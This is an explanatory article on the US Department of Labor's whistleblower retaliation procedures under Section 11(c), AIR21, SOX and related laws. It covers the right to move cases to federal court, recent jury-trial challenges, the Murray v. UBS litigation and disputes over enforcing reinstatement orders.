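# The OSHA whistleblower complaint procedure and the right to move a case to federal court

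## From 1970 to 2000: how the Labor Department route was built and how it works

In the United States, workers can file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger or a breach of the law. About two dozen federal laws allow these complaints, covering areas such as trucking, nuclear power and securities fraud. Many of these laws also let the worker move the case to a federal district court if the department takes too long. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would extend both options to people who report problems with artificial intelligence.

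The worker who complains is the complainant, and the employer or person they accuse is the respondent. The Secretary of Labor has the formal authority to decide these cases but has delegated the work to three bodies inside the department. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), better known for inspecting workplaces, receives and investigates the complaints. Administrative law judges (ALJs), who work for the department and are not members of the federal courts, hold the hearings. The Administrative Review Board (ARB) reviews the ALJs' decisions.

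OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) divides the 25 laws it covers into two groups. Three are "district court statutes", under which the government has to sue the employer. The other 22 are "administrative statutes", under which the Labor Department can decide the case itself. Because a complainant's position differs so much between the two groups, it makes sense to ask first which one a law belongs to.

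### Section 11(c), the model of 1970

The oldest procedure comes from the *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, which Congress passed in 1970. It forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish employees for making a safety complaint, testifying, or using any other right under the Act. The employee has 30 days to complain to the Secretary, who investigates as far as the Secretary thinks appropriate and should report the outcome to the employee within 90 days. If the Secretary finds a violation, the Secretary sues in a federal district court, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The section does not provide for an ALJ hearing or let employees sue on their own.

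So the worker depends on the government's willingness to litigate. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, describes the department's internal process. When investigators find reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred, the case goes to the department's lawyers in the Office of the Solicitor, who decide whether to pursue it in court. Otherwise, OSHA dismisses the complaint, and the complainant can ask OSHA's whistleblower directorate to review the dismissal. The directorate can uphold the dismissal, order more investigation, or refer the case to the Solicitor.

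The firm wrongly presents this as the procedure for all 25 laws. It fits Section 11(c), and OSHA's manual groups only two other laws with it, one on asbestos and one on shipping containers. The mistake is easy to make, since by the firm's own figures about 70% of the retaliation complaints OSHA receives concern the 1970 Act. But it could harm an accountant who has reported fraud, for example, by suggesting that once OSHA dismisses the complaint, only the government can take the case further. In fact, the accountant can then request a hearing before a judge.

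### How Congress arrived at AIR21

The other procedure developed over the following decades. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982, which protects truck drivers among others, allowed the department to order an employer to reinstate a worker before a full hearing. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted this as long as the employer was first told the substance of the evidence and given a chance to answer it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, as later amended, set a special test of causation for nuclear workers. In *Trimmer v. U.S. Department of Labor* (1999), a federal appeals court described part of that test as a gatekeeping device against frivolous complaints.

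Both features appear in the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, or AIR21, which became law on April 5, 2000. It originally protected employees of airlines and their contractors who reported safety violations, and it now also covers aircraft manufacturers and suppliers. Most people who use the AIR21 procedure today work outside aviation, because later laws adopt it by reference, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) on fraud at public companies. The steps for a complaint under those laws are therefore set out in an aviation statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b).

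### The AIR21 route, step by step

OSHA's rule *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) describes the route under a 2020 law (AMLA) that borrows AIR21's procedure with some changes. The table below follows that rule and notes where other laws differ.

| Stage | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to OSHA | 90 days after the retaliation; 180 under SOX and several other laws | OSHA, on whether the complaint is in time |
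| Respondent's written answer | 20 days after receiving notice | No decision at this stage |
| Screening for a prima facie showing | No separate limit | OSHA |
| Investigation, findings and any preliminary order | 60 days after filing | OSHA |
| Objection and request for a hearing | 30 days after receiving the findings | Either party may object |
| Hearing and decision | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of days | ALJ |
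| Petition for review | 30 days after the ALJ's decision; shorter under some laws | ARB, which has 30 days to accept or refuse |
| Decision on review | 120 days after the hearing concludes, which the rule normally counts from 30 days after the ALJ's decision | ARB, subject to the Secretary |
| Petition to a federal court | 60 days after the final order | U.S. court of appeals |

A complainant can file informally in writing, by telephone or through an online form, in any language, and someone else can file for them with their consent. The filing period starts when the employer has made its decision and told the worker, which may be weeks before the last day of work. A worker who complains to the wrong agency within the time limit may get an extension, but extensions are not guaranteed. In February 2026, the Administrative Review Board upheld an ALJ's dismissal of several complaints as too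 late in *Robles v. Mr. Bults, Inc.*, and it refused to reconsider two weeks later.

OSHA then notifies the respondent of the allegations and the substance of the evidence. It also informs the Federal Aviation Administration in AIR21 cases and the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in AMLA cases. The respondent can submit a statement and documents and ask for a meeting. Each side can see the other's submissions, with confidential details removed, and reply to them.

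Before OSHA may investigate, the complainant has to make a prima facie showing, meaning an account that would support the claim if nobody rebutted it. The account needs four elements:

- the worker did something the law protects, such as reporting a violation;
- the respondent knew or suspected it;
- the worker suffered some adverse action, such as dismissal;
- the circumstances suggest that the report contributed to that action.

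This standard is easy to meet because OSHA interviews complainants to fill gaps in what they wrote, and a firing soon after the report can be enough to satisfy the fourth element. The respondent can stop the investigation at this point, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

If the case goes forward, OSHA has 60 days from filing to issue written findings, though this is best read as a target. AIR21 itself does not let the complainant move the case to a trial court when the department is late; Congress added that right, known as the kick-out, in later laws. If OSHA finds reasonable cause and intends to order reinstatement, it must first show the respondent the evidence and allow 10 business days for a response, the safeguard from *Brock*. It then issues its findings with a preliminary order for reinstatement and other relief.

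Either side has 30 days to object. If nobody does, the findings and the order become the department's final decision and no court can review them. A complainant whose claim OSHA has rejected therefore loses the case for good by missing the deadline. An objection suspends the money and other relief in the preliminary order, but not reinstatement. The respondent must take the worker back while the dispute continues unless an ALJ grants a stay, and under OSHA's rule ALJs should do so only in exceptional circumstances.

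The ALJ hears the case de novo, meaning without deference to OSHA's findings. Formal rules of evidence do not apply, and the judge can limit the exchange of documents and testimony before the hearing to save time. The ALJ cannot send a case back for a better investigation, but a complainant whom OSHA turned away at the screening stage can still have the judge consider the claim on its merits. OSHA ordinarily expects to stay out of the hearing, so the complainant usually has to prove the case alone or pay a lawyer to do it. Under Section 11(c), by contrast, government lawyers handle the case, if they choose to bring it.

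Objecting does not guarantee a full hearing either. In *Kossen v. Asia Pacific Airlines*, an AIR21 case, the complainant alleged that in June 2022 the airline gave a prospective employer inaccurate pilot records. OSHA dismissed the complaint, the complainant objected, and the ALJ decided the case by summary decision, without a full hearing. The Administrative Review Board affirmed in May 2025, almost three years after the alleged retaliation.

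A party who loses before the ALJ can petition the ARB, but the deadline varies by statute. AMLA's rule allows 30 days. The rule for the motor-vehicle safety law allows 14, according to *Decision and orders of the Administrative Review Board* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The pipeline safety rule allows 10 business days, in the version that the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces. If a party misses the deadline, the ALJ's decision becomes final and the party can no longer go to court. The ARB can decline a petition. If it accepts one, it upholds the ALJ's factual findings that are supported by substantial evidence and decides legal questions for itself. Since 2020 the Secretary has been able to take over a case after the ARB rules, so an ARB decision becomes final only after 28 days, or later if a party asks for the Secretary's review.

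The final appeal goes to the federal court of appeals for the area where the retaliation allegedly took place or where the complainant lived at the time. The court reviews the department's record rather than holding a new trial.

The parties can settle at any point before the final order, but OSHA has to approve a settlement during the investigation, and the ALJ or the ARB has to approve one later. An approved settlement counts as the Secretary's final order, so either side can ask a federal district court to enforce it.

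### Who has to prove what

The causation test has two parts and favours the worker more than most employment law does. First, the complainant must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the protected report was a contributing factor in what the employer did. A contributing factor is one that affected the outcome in some way, even if it was not the main reason. The complainant can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as suspicious timing, shifting explanations, open hostility to the report, or rules the employer applied only to this worker. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a SOX case, the Supreme Court confirmed that the worker need not prove retaliatory intent.

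If the complainant succeeds, the burden moves to the employer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. OSHA explains this standard as proof that something is highly probable or reasonably certain, which is much stricter than "more likely than not".

In an invented case, an airline mechanic reports that a colleague signed off an inspection that never happened. Nine days later the airline dismisses the mechanic for arriving late four times that quarter. The mechanic really was late, but in an email about the dismissal a manager complains of "the trouble over that inspection". The email and the timing should be enough to meet the first part of the test, even if the lateness mattered more to the manager. The airline then has to do more than point to a good reason for dismissal. It will probably win if its records show that it dismisses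 every mechanic who is late four times, but it will probably lose if others who were late six times got a warning.

The ALJ and OSHA apply the same two-part test, although at OSHA's stage the complainant needs to show only reasonable cause on the first part. Section 11(c) forbids punishing an employee "because" of a protected act and does not contain the two-part test.

### Challenges to a hearing without a jury

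ALJ hearings have no jury, and employers have recently begun to argue that this makes them unconstitutional. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The jury right has an exception for "public rights", which the Court has never fully defined. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) gives immigration, tax collection and public benefits as examples.

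Whistleblower cases were among the first at the Labor Department to be affected. By August 2024, Perdue Farms and Comcast had both sued to stop the department from hearing such cases (Bloomberg Law, *Business Assault on DOL Judges Begins With Whistleblower Claims*, 2024). Comcast was facing a SOX complaint by two former executives, whose lawyer replied that *Jarkesy* was different because the government had started that case, whereas two workers had started the one against Comcast (XM, *Comcast sues US Labor Department to shut down whistleblower case*). In September 2025, a federal judge in Virginia ruled against Comcast, finding that sending the case to an ALJ did not violate the Seventh Amendment (Law360, *Comcast Corporation et al v. United States Department Of Labor et al*).

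A year later, on September 3, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven Midwestern and Southern states, ruled the other way and vacated an award against BNSF Railway. The company had dismissed Dale Gourneau, who inspected railroad cars, in January 2020, and he complained to OSHA of retaliation for reporting a safety hazard. An ALJ ordered reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees, and the ARB affirmed. Law360's *8th Circ. Vacates DOL Penalty In BNSF Retaliation Row* puts the award at $220,000. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Secretary U.S. Department of Labor*, reasoned that the claim resembles a traditional wrongful-discharge suit and that back pay and damages are remedies juries have always handled. A jury must therefore decide liability and money before anyone rules on reinstatement.

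The department mainly replied that the public rights exception applies, relying on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to penalize breaches of workplace safety rules without a jury. The Second Circuit had sided with the department on this question in *Yellow Freight System v. Martin* (1993). Colloton disagreed with both points. Gourneau's case involved one private party accusing another of a wrong, rather than the enforcement of a technical safety code. This reverses the Comcast executives' argument, because the fact that a worker rather than the government brings the claim becomes a reason for having a jury. The court also pointed to the railroad law's kick-out, which lets an employee go to court after 210 days, where either side can ask for a jury. The court reasoned that the employer's right to a jury should not depend on how quickly the Secretary works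 and what the employee prefers.

The ruling binds only within the Eighth Circuit, and it concerned the railroad law, which allows punitive damages, while many of the other laws do not. The difference in damages probably does little to limit the ruling's reach, because the court treated ordinary back pay and compensatory damages as matters for a jury too. The kick-out argument applies to any law that offers a jury in district court, including AMLA. OSHA's investigations look safer from challenge than the hearings, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that an agency may reach non-binding conclusions about a company so long as the company can get a full trial before it has to pay.

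The Supreme Court may be the next to address whether a claim resembling breach of contract belongs before a jury. It has agreed to hear *Sun Valley Orchard*, in which the Third Circuit held that the Labor Department could not use its in-house process to penalize a farm for breaking the terms of foreign workers' jobs. The case concerns a visa program, not whistleblowers, but it raises the same question.

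Employers also make a second argument, that the law protects ALJs too strongly from removal by the president. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court in the Comcast case that it would no longer defend those protections (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Ends Defense of In-House Judge in Comcast Whistleblower Case*, 2025). That December, Judge Sim Lake in Texas stopped the Labor Department from proceeding with a former Kinder Morgan employee's complaint while the gas company pursues this argument (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case*, 2025). Making ALJs easier to remove might resolve that objection, but it would not help an employer like BNSF that wants a jury.

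## From 2002: the right to take the case to federal court

Many complainants have been able to move their cases out of Labor Department hearings since 2002, though employers have only recently begun to challenge those hearings. That year, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed SOX to restore trust in the financial markets. SOX adopted AIR21's complaint procedure and added the kick-out, the right to sue in a federal district court when the department is late in deciding a case.

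### What Congress added and why

A worker seeking relief under SOX first files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary "has not issued a final decision within 180 days" and nobody shows that the worker's bad faith caused the delay, the worker can start a new case in a federal district court, however small the sum at stake.

The Fourth Circuit gave the fullest explanation of this arrangement's purpose in *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory Company*. Writing for the court, Davis (2009) said that Congress had set an aggressive timetable and had reasonably provided another forum in case the department missed it. He noted that workers also had to act quickly under SOX, since at the time they had only 90 days to complain. Delay in a fraud case can hurt investors as well as the person who lost a job.

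The department could hardly keep to this timetable in a contested case. AIR21's time limits for the investigation, objections and final order add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing. A complainant who keeps a SOX case going can therefore expect the kick-out to become available even if the department meets every deadline. Many later laws set the waiting period at 210 days, the same total, though none of them includes a reason for the figure.

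### The three conditions

A worker must complain to OSHA before taking a SOX claim to federal court. In *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019), which FindLaw reproduces, the Second Circuit held that the district court had no jurisdiction over Erin Daly's SOX claim because she had not exhausted the agency route, meaning she had not used it properly first. Daly, who worked for Citigroup from 2007 to 2014, had complained to OSHA too late, according to Midpage's case summary, *Daly v. Citigroup Inc*.

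The Third Circuit disagrees about the nature of the rule. In *Jaludi v. Citigroup*, also on FindLaw, it held that neither the filing deadline nor the duty to exhaust is jurisdictional. A court must dismiss a case outside its jurisdiction even if the employer never raises the problem, but it may be able to excuse a breach of an ordinary rule. The Third Circuit still affirmed the dismissal of Jaludi's claims as untimely because he had waited more than two years after the last alleged retaliation to go to OSHA, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Untimely SOX Whistleblower Claims*.

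The complaint to OSHA also limits what the worker can bring to court later. *Clarification of Procedures for Closing Investigations Based on a "Kick-Out"* (Yebesi, 2018), a memo from OSHA's acting whistleblower director to regional staff, makes complainants responsible for calculating a separate waiting period for each claim, and for each respondent or act of retaliation they add. If a worker names the company in January and adds a supervisor in April, the case against the supervisor may not be ready for court until three months after the case against the company. By the same reasoning, no waiting period starts for a supervisor whom the worker never names to OSHA.

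**No final decision in time.** The waiting period starts on the day of the complaint. Yebesi defined a final decision as an ARB decision, or an ALJ decision or OSHA finding that nobody has appealed. An OSHA finding therefore does not end the right to sue if someone objects to it in time.

Suppose OSHA rejects an accountant's SOX complaint on day 100. If the accountant objects within 30 days, the case goes to an administrative law judge, and the accountant can sue in federal court once day 180 has passed without a final decision. If the accountant does not object, OSHA's finding becomes final around day 130, and the accountant can no longer go to court. Even an accountant who plans to sue therefore needs to file the objection first.

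Waiting too long is also risky. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2015) describes *Levi v. Anheuser-Busch* (2008), in which a federal court in Missouri dismissed three SOX claims because the ARB had already ruled on them, which left the court of appeals as the only place to challenge the result. Read literally, the statute might allow a suit whenever the final decision comes after day 180, even if the worker sues after receiving it. Davis left that question open, so a complainant who wants a jury would be wise to sue before the ARB decides.

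**No bad-faith delay by the complainant.** Careless or slow conduct is not enough to lose the right. The Department of Labor digest includes several cases in which employers tried to show bad faith and failed:

- In *Murray v. TXU Corp.* (2003), which has no connection with the UBS case below, the worker's lawyer sent the complaint to the Secretary in Washington instead of the local OSHA office and never asked what had happened to it.
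- In *Collins v. Beazer Homes* (2004), OSHA's file suggested that the worker had not fully cooperated and that settlement talks had slowed the investigation.
- In *Vroom v. General Electric* (2010), the complainant had amended the complaints and changed the respondents. The ARB did not see this as an attempt to run out the clock, and it noted that he had stayed six months beyond the 180 days.
- In *Candler v. URS Corp.* (2013), the employer argued that the complainant had told the ALJ she would not go to court. The ARB let her go anyway.

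The court in *Murray v. TXU* also put the burden of showing bad faith on the employer, although the statute does not assign it to either side.

### Which laws have a kick-out

Yebesi counted 11 laws with a kick-out among the 22 that OSHA then enforced. Congress has since added three more, on tax, antitrust crimes and money laundering, which brings the count to 14 of the 25 laws in OSHA's current manual. Each of the three has a 180-day waiting period. OSHA set out the agency steps for them in three rules: *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Taxpayer First Act* (2022), the antitrust rule (OSHA, 2023), and the AMLA rule (2025).

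| Waiting period | Laws | Court also open for 90 days after OSHA's findings? |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | SOX; Taxpayer First Act (2019); Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (2020); AMLA | No |
| 210 days | Laws on railroads, trucking, public transit, seamen and motor-vehicle safety | No |
| 210 days | Laws on consumer products, consumer finance, food safety and health insurance | Yes |
| 365 days | Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) | No |
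| No kick-out | AIR21; pipeline safety; six environmental laws; Section 11(c); the asbestos and shipping-container laws | No |

The 90-day option helps complainants whom OSHA turns down early. If OSHA rejects a bank employee's consumer-finance complaint on day 50, the employee can go to court at once instead of waiting until day 210. But Yebesi warned that the complainant may still need to object to the findings to keep the right to sue. It is safest to object within 30 days and sue within 90 days.

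The last row of the table leads to some odd results. An airline mechanic has to keep a case with the department however long it takes, while a railroad mechanic with a similar complaint can move it to federal court after seven months. The pilot in *Kossen*, the AIR21 case that took almost three years, did not have that choice. Neither do workers who report pollution under the six environmental laws, which cover drinking water, water pollution, air pollution, toxic substances, solid waste and the cleanup of contaminated sites.

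### How the move works

The complainant files a complaint in the district court and, within seven days, sends a court-stamped copy to whichever part of the department has the case. If that is an ALJ or the ARB, the complainant should also send OSHA a courtesy copy. Until 2011, complainants had to give the department 15 days' notice before they sued. OSHA dropped that rule after a member of the public objected that it restricted the right to go to court.

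Many complainants still announce in advance that they plan to go to federal court. Some officials used to close the agency case as soon as they heard this, before there was any case in court. In *Glista v. Norfolk Southern* (2014), an ALJ had done so, and the railroad then asked the court to throw out the worker's suit because of the ALJ's dismissal. Yebesi therefore told investigators to suspend a case when they hear of such a plan and to close it only when the stamped copy arrives. If no copy comes within about 30 days, they should ask whether the complainant still wants to go to federal court and resume the investigation if not. OSHA has since archived the memo, with a warning that it may no longer represent the agency's policy.

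Once the complainant sues in federal court, the agency case ends. In *Koeck v. General Electric* (2008), the employer asked the ARB to hold its case open while the parties tried mediation. According to the Department of Labor digest, the ARB ruled that the complainant's suit had taken away its power to decide the claim. The ARB has been more forgiving when the complainant has not yet sued. In *Wimer-Gonzales v. J.C. Penney* (2012), a complainant without a lawyer filed a paper titled as a notice of intent to sue, although she only meant to point out that the 180 days had passed. The ARB dismissed her appeal but restored it when she explained.

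A worker who already has another case in court can sometimes add the whistleblower claim to it. In *Richardson v. Fluor Corp.* (2014), a nuclear worker sued for disability discrimination and said in his court papers that he would add a whistleblower claim if the department had not ruled within a year. When the year passed without a ruling, the court let him add it and gave the employer a limited chance to question him again.

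The district court hears the case de novo, so neither side can rely on what OSHA or an ALJ concluded. This helps a complainant who did badly at the department, but one who won there has to win again. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave either side in a SOX suit the right to a jury. It also stopped employers from forcing SOX claims into arbitration under agreements signed before the dispute. Other claims may not have this protection, and the Second Circuit sent the rest of Daly's case to arbitration.

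The AIR21 burdens of proof still apply in federal court. A jury is available there, so moving the case avoids the constitutional objection that BNSF raised successfully in the Eighth Circuit.

### Leaving after a long agency case

SOX does not require a complainant to move to federal court soon after day 180. A worker can go through an investigation, lose before an ALJ, and then start again in court. In comments on the department's SOX rules in 2004, the Secretary called such duplicate litigation a waste of resources for the parties, the department and the courts. The Secretary expected judges to apply preclusion, the doctrine that stops people from litigating the same question twice. The Secretary also suggested that if a case was only waiting for a decision, a court could order the department to issue it promptly.

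David Stone's case tested that view. Stone was a director at Instrumentation Laboratory, which makes diagnostic equipment for hospitals. He reported that the company had failed to track and pay fees to hospital purchasing groups, leaving it with a liability of at least half a million dollars. The company dismissed him in March 2006, and he complained to OSHA on June 19. OSHA issued its findings 198 days later, after the SOX period had passed. Stone objected, but the ALJ refused his request to gather evidence and ruled for the company without a full hearing in September 2007. He petitioned the ARB, which accepted the case. Before his first brief was due, he gave notice that he was moving the case to federal court, and he sued there that November, 17 months after his complaint.

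The district judge followed the Secretary's suggestion, holding that the ALJ's ruling barred the suit and ordering the ARB to decide the appeal within 90 days. The Fourth Circuit reversed. Davis reasoned that de novo review means considering a question as if nobody had decided it, which a court cannot do while treating an ALJ's ruling as binding. The department's own rules also allowed for suits during an ARB appeal, since they required notice to the ARB. The company argued that repeating so much work would be absurd. Davis replied that Congress was entitled to value speed over efficiency, and that only Congress could change an unworkable timetable. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2010), a federal court in Massachusetts also refused to apply preclusion while an appeal inside the department was pending. A Louisiana court had applied it in 2006.

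*Stone* is a convincing reading of the statute, but the department's objection has more force as policy. The employer may pay to defend the same case twice, and it has no kick-out right of its own. A complainant can also wait to see how the ALJ's hearing goes and move to federal court if it goes badly. The rule Congress chose would be easier to defend if the department could usually finish within 180 days. But in Stone's case the ARB remarked that this period has usually expired by the time it receives a petition.

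The ARB has found one way to limit forum shopping, in which a party moves between courts or agencies to find the most favorable one. In *Jordan v. Sprint Nextel* (2012), the complainant planned to take the first of three SOX complaints to court and keep the other two at the department. The complaints overlapped, and the ARB dismissed the two appeals so that a single court could hear everything. A complainant can therefore choose when to go to court but may have to take the whole dispute there.

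### Murray v. UBS, from complaint to settlement

The department did nothing about Trevor Murray's complaint, so a jury decided his case. UBS, the Swiss bank, hired Murray in 2011 to write research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to certify that his research was independent of the bank's traders. According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by his lawyers, Anand, Karlan and colleagues (2025), the traders pressed him to support their business, and in December 2011 he told his supervisor that this was illegal. He complained again in January. The supervisor, who had recently given him a glowing review, recommended removing him or moving him to a job that required no certification. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint.

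Murray complained to the Labor Department in August 2012. The department took no action, so he could sue after 180 days, in early 2013. Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* dates the suit that went to trial to February 13, 2014. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) says he first sued the bank in 2012.

The trial lasted more than two weeks. UBS argued that it had cut Murray's job for financial reasons, that nobody had pressed him to skew his research, and that he had never reported any pressure. In December 2017 the jury found that his reports of pressure had contributed to his dismissal, and that UBS had not proved it would have dismissed him anyway. The jury awarded him $903,300.

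The Second Circuit threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told the jury that it had to find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in February 2024, by nine votes to none according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The worker must still show that the employer acted because of the report, but the contributing-factor test already covers this. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower without hostility, for example to satisfy its traders, can therefore be liable.

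UBS had also objected to the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The Supreme Court left that objection undecided. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges on the Second Circuit panel found the instruction too broad and threw out the verdict again. They reasoned that "tended to" might lead jurors to ask whether whistleblowing generally gets people dismissed, rather than whether it got Murray dismissed. They also reasoned that "affect in any way" could cover influences that did not help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower for other reasons. The whistleblower's report has then affected how the dismissal happens without helping to cause it.

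Judge Pérez dissented. She had trouble imagining a reasonable juror who would misunderstand the instruction so badly. The jury also found that UBS had not shown it would have dismissed Murray anyway, which seems to support her. A jury that had only confused a general tendency with an actual cause would have had less reason to reject the bank's explanation.

The ruling made the test somewhat harder for SOX complainants in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the Second Circuit covers. For a complainant to win there, the jury must find that the report actually caused or helped cause the dismissal. Anand and colleagues counted eight other circuits that use the broader definition of a contributing factor under AIR21, as does the ARB. The majority said that none of the decisions Murray cited had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury. The wording probably matters most in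 cases that rest on suspicious timing, and least where a manager has written down the reason for the dismissal.

Murray asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, but it declined on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog. On February 19, 2026, the trial judge ordered a full retrial. The two sides reached a settlement in principle three weeks later, and the judge dismissed the case on March 12, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*. The dismissal came more than 13 years after Murray complained to the Labor Department.

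## Remedies, results and staffing up to 2026

UBS settled with Murray before a second jury could decide what it owed him. The amount a complainant can win varies by law, and some employers refuse to reinstate a worker even after OSHA orders them to.

### What a winning complainant can recover

| Remedy | SOX | Railroad and trucking laws | AMLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
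| Back pay | Full amount, with interest | Full amount, with interest | Twice the amount, with interest |
| Other losses | Special damages | Compensatory damages | Compensatory damages |
| Punitive damages | No | Up to $250,000 | Not listed |
| Legal costs and lawyers' fees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A manager who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months after being dismissed could recover $450,000 in back pay under SOX and $900,000 under AMLA, before interest and fees. The railroad law would allow at most $700,000 for the same lost pay, and only if the employer's conduct justified the full $250,000 in punitive damages. AMLA doubles back pay for every employee who wins, which is worth more than the maximum punitive award once back pay exceeds $250,000. Punitive damages could matter more for a truck driver who earned $60,000 a year. Back pay for 18 months would be $90,000, or $180,000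 if doubled, while the trucking law allows up to $340,000 with punitive damages included. Earnings from a new job normally reduce back pay, so doubling does little for someone who soon finds equally good work.

Judges usually expect the worker to be reinstated, even if nobody at the company wants that. In *Welch v. Cardinal Bankshares* (2005), according to the Department of Labor digest, a small bank argued against reinstating its chief financial officer because he had made serious errors, shareholders had since re-elected the directors who dismissed him, his colleagues distrusted him, and his return would displace an innocent successor. The administrative law judge rejected all four arguments. For example, the bank had known about the errors before it dismissed him, and the successor had probably known about the dispute.

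If reinstatement is unrealistic, a judge can award front pay, which compensates for lost future earnings. In *Hagman v. Washington Mutual Bank* (2006), reinstatement would have meant dealing with a manager who had threatened the complainant. The ALJ awarded her $642,941, on the assumption that her career would take ten years to recover. But complainants must support a front pay claim with evidence. In *Jones v. Southpeak Interactive* (2013), a chief financial officer won before a jury and asked for five years of front pay. The court gave her none because she had offered little to support the five-year figure or her assumption that she would otherwise have found an equally well-paid job immediately.

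### When an employer ignores a reinstatement order

Under SOX, it is unclear whether any court can make an employer obey a preliminary order to take the worker back.

The problem lies in the wording of AIR21, whose procedure SOX borrows. AIR21 covers preliminary and final orders in separate paragraphs. It lets the Secretary or the worker ask a federal district court to enforce an order "issued under" the paragraph on final orders, but does not mention enforcing preliminary orders. Yet under the same law, an employer's objection does not suspend preliminary reinstatement.

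Competitive Technologies dismissed John Scott Bechtel, a vice president, in June 2003 after he raised concerns about its financial reporting. The Labor Department ordered his reinstatement in February 2005. The company refused, and a district court told it to comply. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies, Inc.* (2006), the three Second Circuit judges who heard the appeal reached three different conclusions about enforcing the reinstatement order.

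Judge Jacobs would have held that the court had no power to enforce preliminary orders. He relied mainly on the statute's text, but he also thought Congress could have had good reasons to make these orders unenforceable. They require only reasonable cause, and a later ruling can reverse them, so enforcement at every stage might send a worker in and out of the job several times. The kick-out also gives the worker another way to reach a court.

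Judge Straub thought the court had the power to enforce the order. He argued that the rule against suspending the order achieves nothing if an employer can ignore it without penalty. A lawsuit that can begin only after 180 days is a poor substitute for an immediate return to work, and airline workers do not have that option. He also argued that colleagues who see a whistleblower gone from the workplace may decide to keep quiet.

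Judge Leval found that neither reading made complete sense of the statute and left the question open. He voted against Bechtel because he accepted the company's other objection, that the department had ordered reinstatement before a hearing without disclosing the evidence, as *Brock* requires. OSHA had given the company a two-page summary of witness statements that named no witnesses and did not mention the undisclosed revenue-sharing agreements at the center of the case. It never gave the company two later statements from Bechtel. Leval noted that this also broke the department's own rules. Employers therefore have a good defense when OSHA withholds evidence, but OSHA can prevent it by making the required disclosures.

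Jacobs and Leval formed a majority to throw out the injunction, but the case set no rule on enforcement. District courts have since disagreed about whether to enforce reinstatement orders. According to the Department of Labor digest, a Tennessee court adopted Straub's reasoning in 2010 and ordered a bank to reinstate its chief financial officer. A Virginia court had refused to enforce Welch's reinstatement in 2006, although he had already won before an ALJ. *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes a growing number of courts that refuse enforcement.

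The New Jersey case in that title concerned Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, who analyzed oil reserves for Exxon Mobil. In 2019, they objected internally that the company had overestimated the value of its production in one oil basin by about $20 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported similar allegations in September 2020, and Exxon fired both within three months. In February 2021, they complained to the Labor Department, which ordered their reinstatement in October 2022. Exxon refused, and the New Jersey court held that it could not intervene.

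In June 2024, more than three years after their complaint and while their appeal was pending, Gulden and Burch used the kick-out to move their case to federal court, and the ALJ closed the agency case. The Third Circuit's *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024) held that the reinstatement order had ended with the agency case, so there was nothing left to enforce. Exxon had by then disobeyed the order for more than 600 days. The court also vacated the New Jersey ruling, so the case did not settle whether courts can enforce such orders.

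Judge Freeman dissented. She was not convinced that a kick-out cancels the order, because the department closes the case only due to its own delay, which casts no doubt on its finding for the worker. But she agreed with Jacobs that a district court could not enforce the order anyway.

Outside groups had taken opposite sides in the appeal. The National Whistleblower Center warned in *NWC Submits Amicus Brief Defending Preliminary Reinstatement of Exxon Whistleblowers* (2023) that SOX's protections would disappear without enforcement. This overstates the effect, because the worker can still win reinstatement and back pay at the end of the case. Employer groups went beyond the question of enforcement and argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supplemental Coalition Amicus Brief Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024) that SOX does not adopt AIR21's remedial powers at all. That reading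 would call into question the department's authority to issue preliminary orders in SOX cases.

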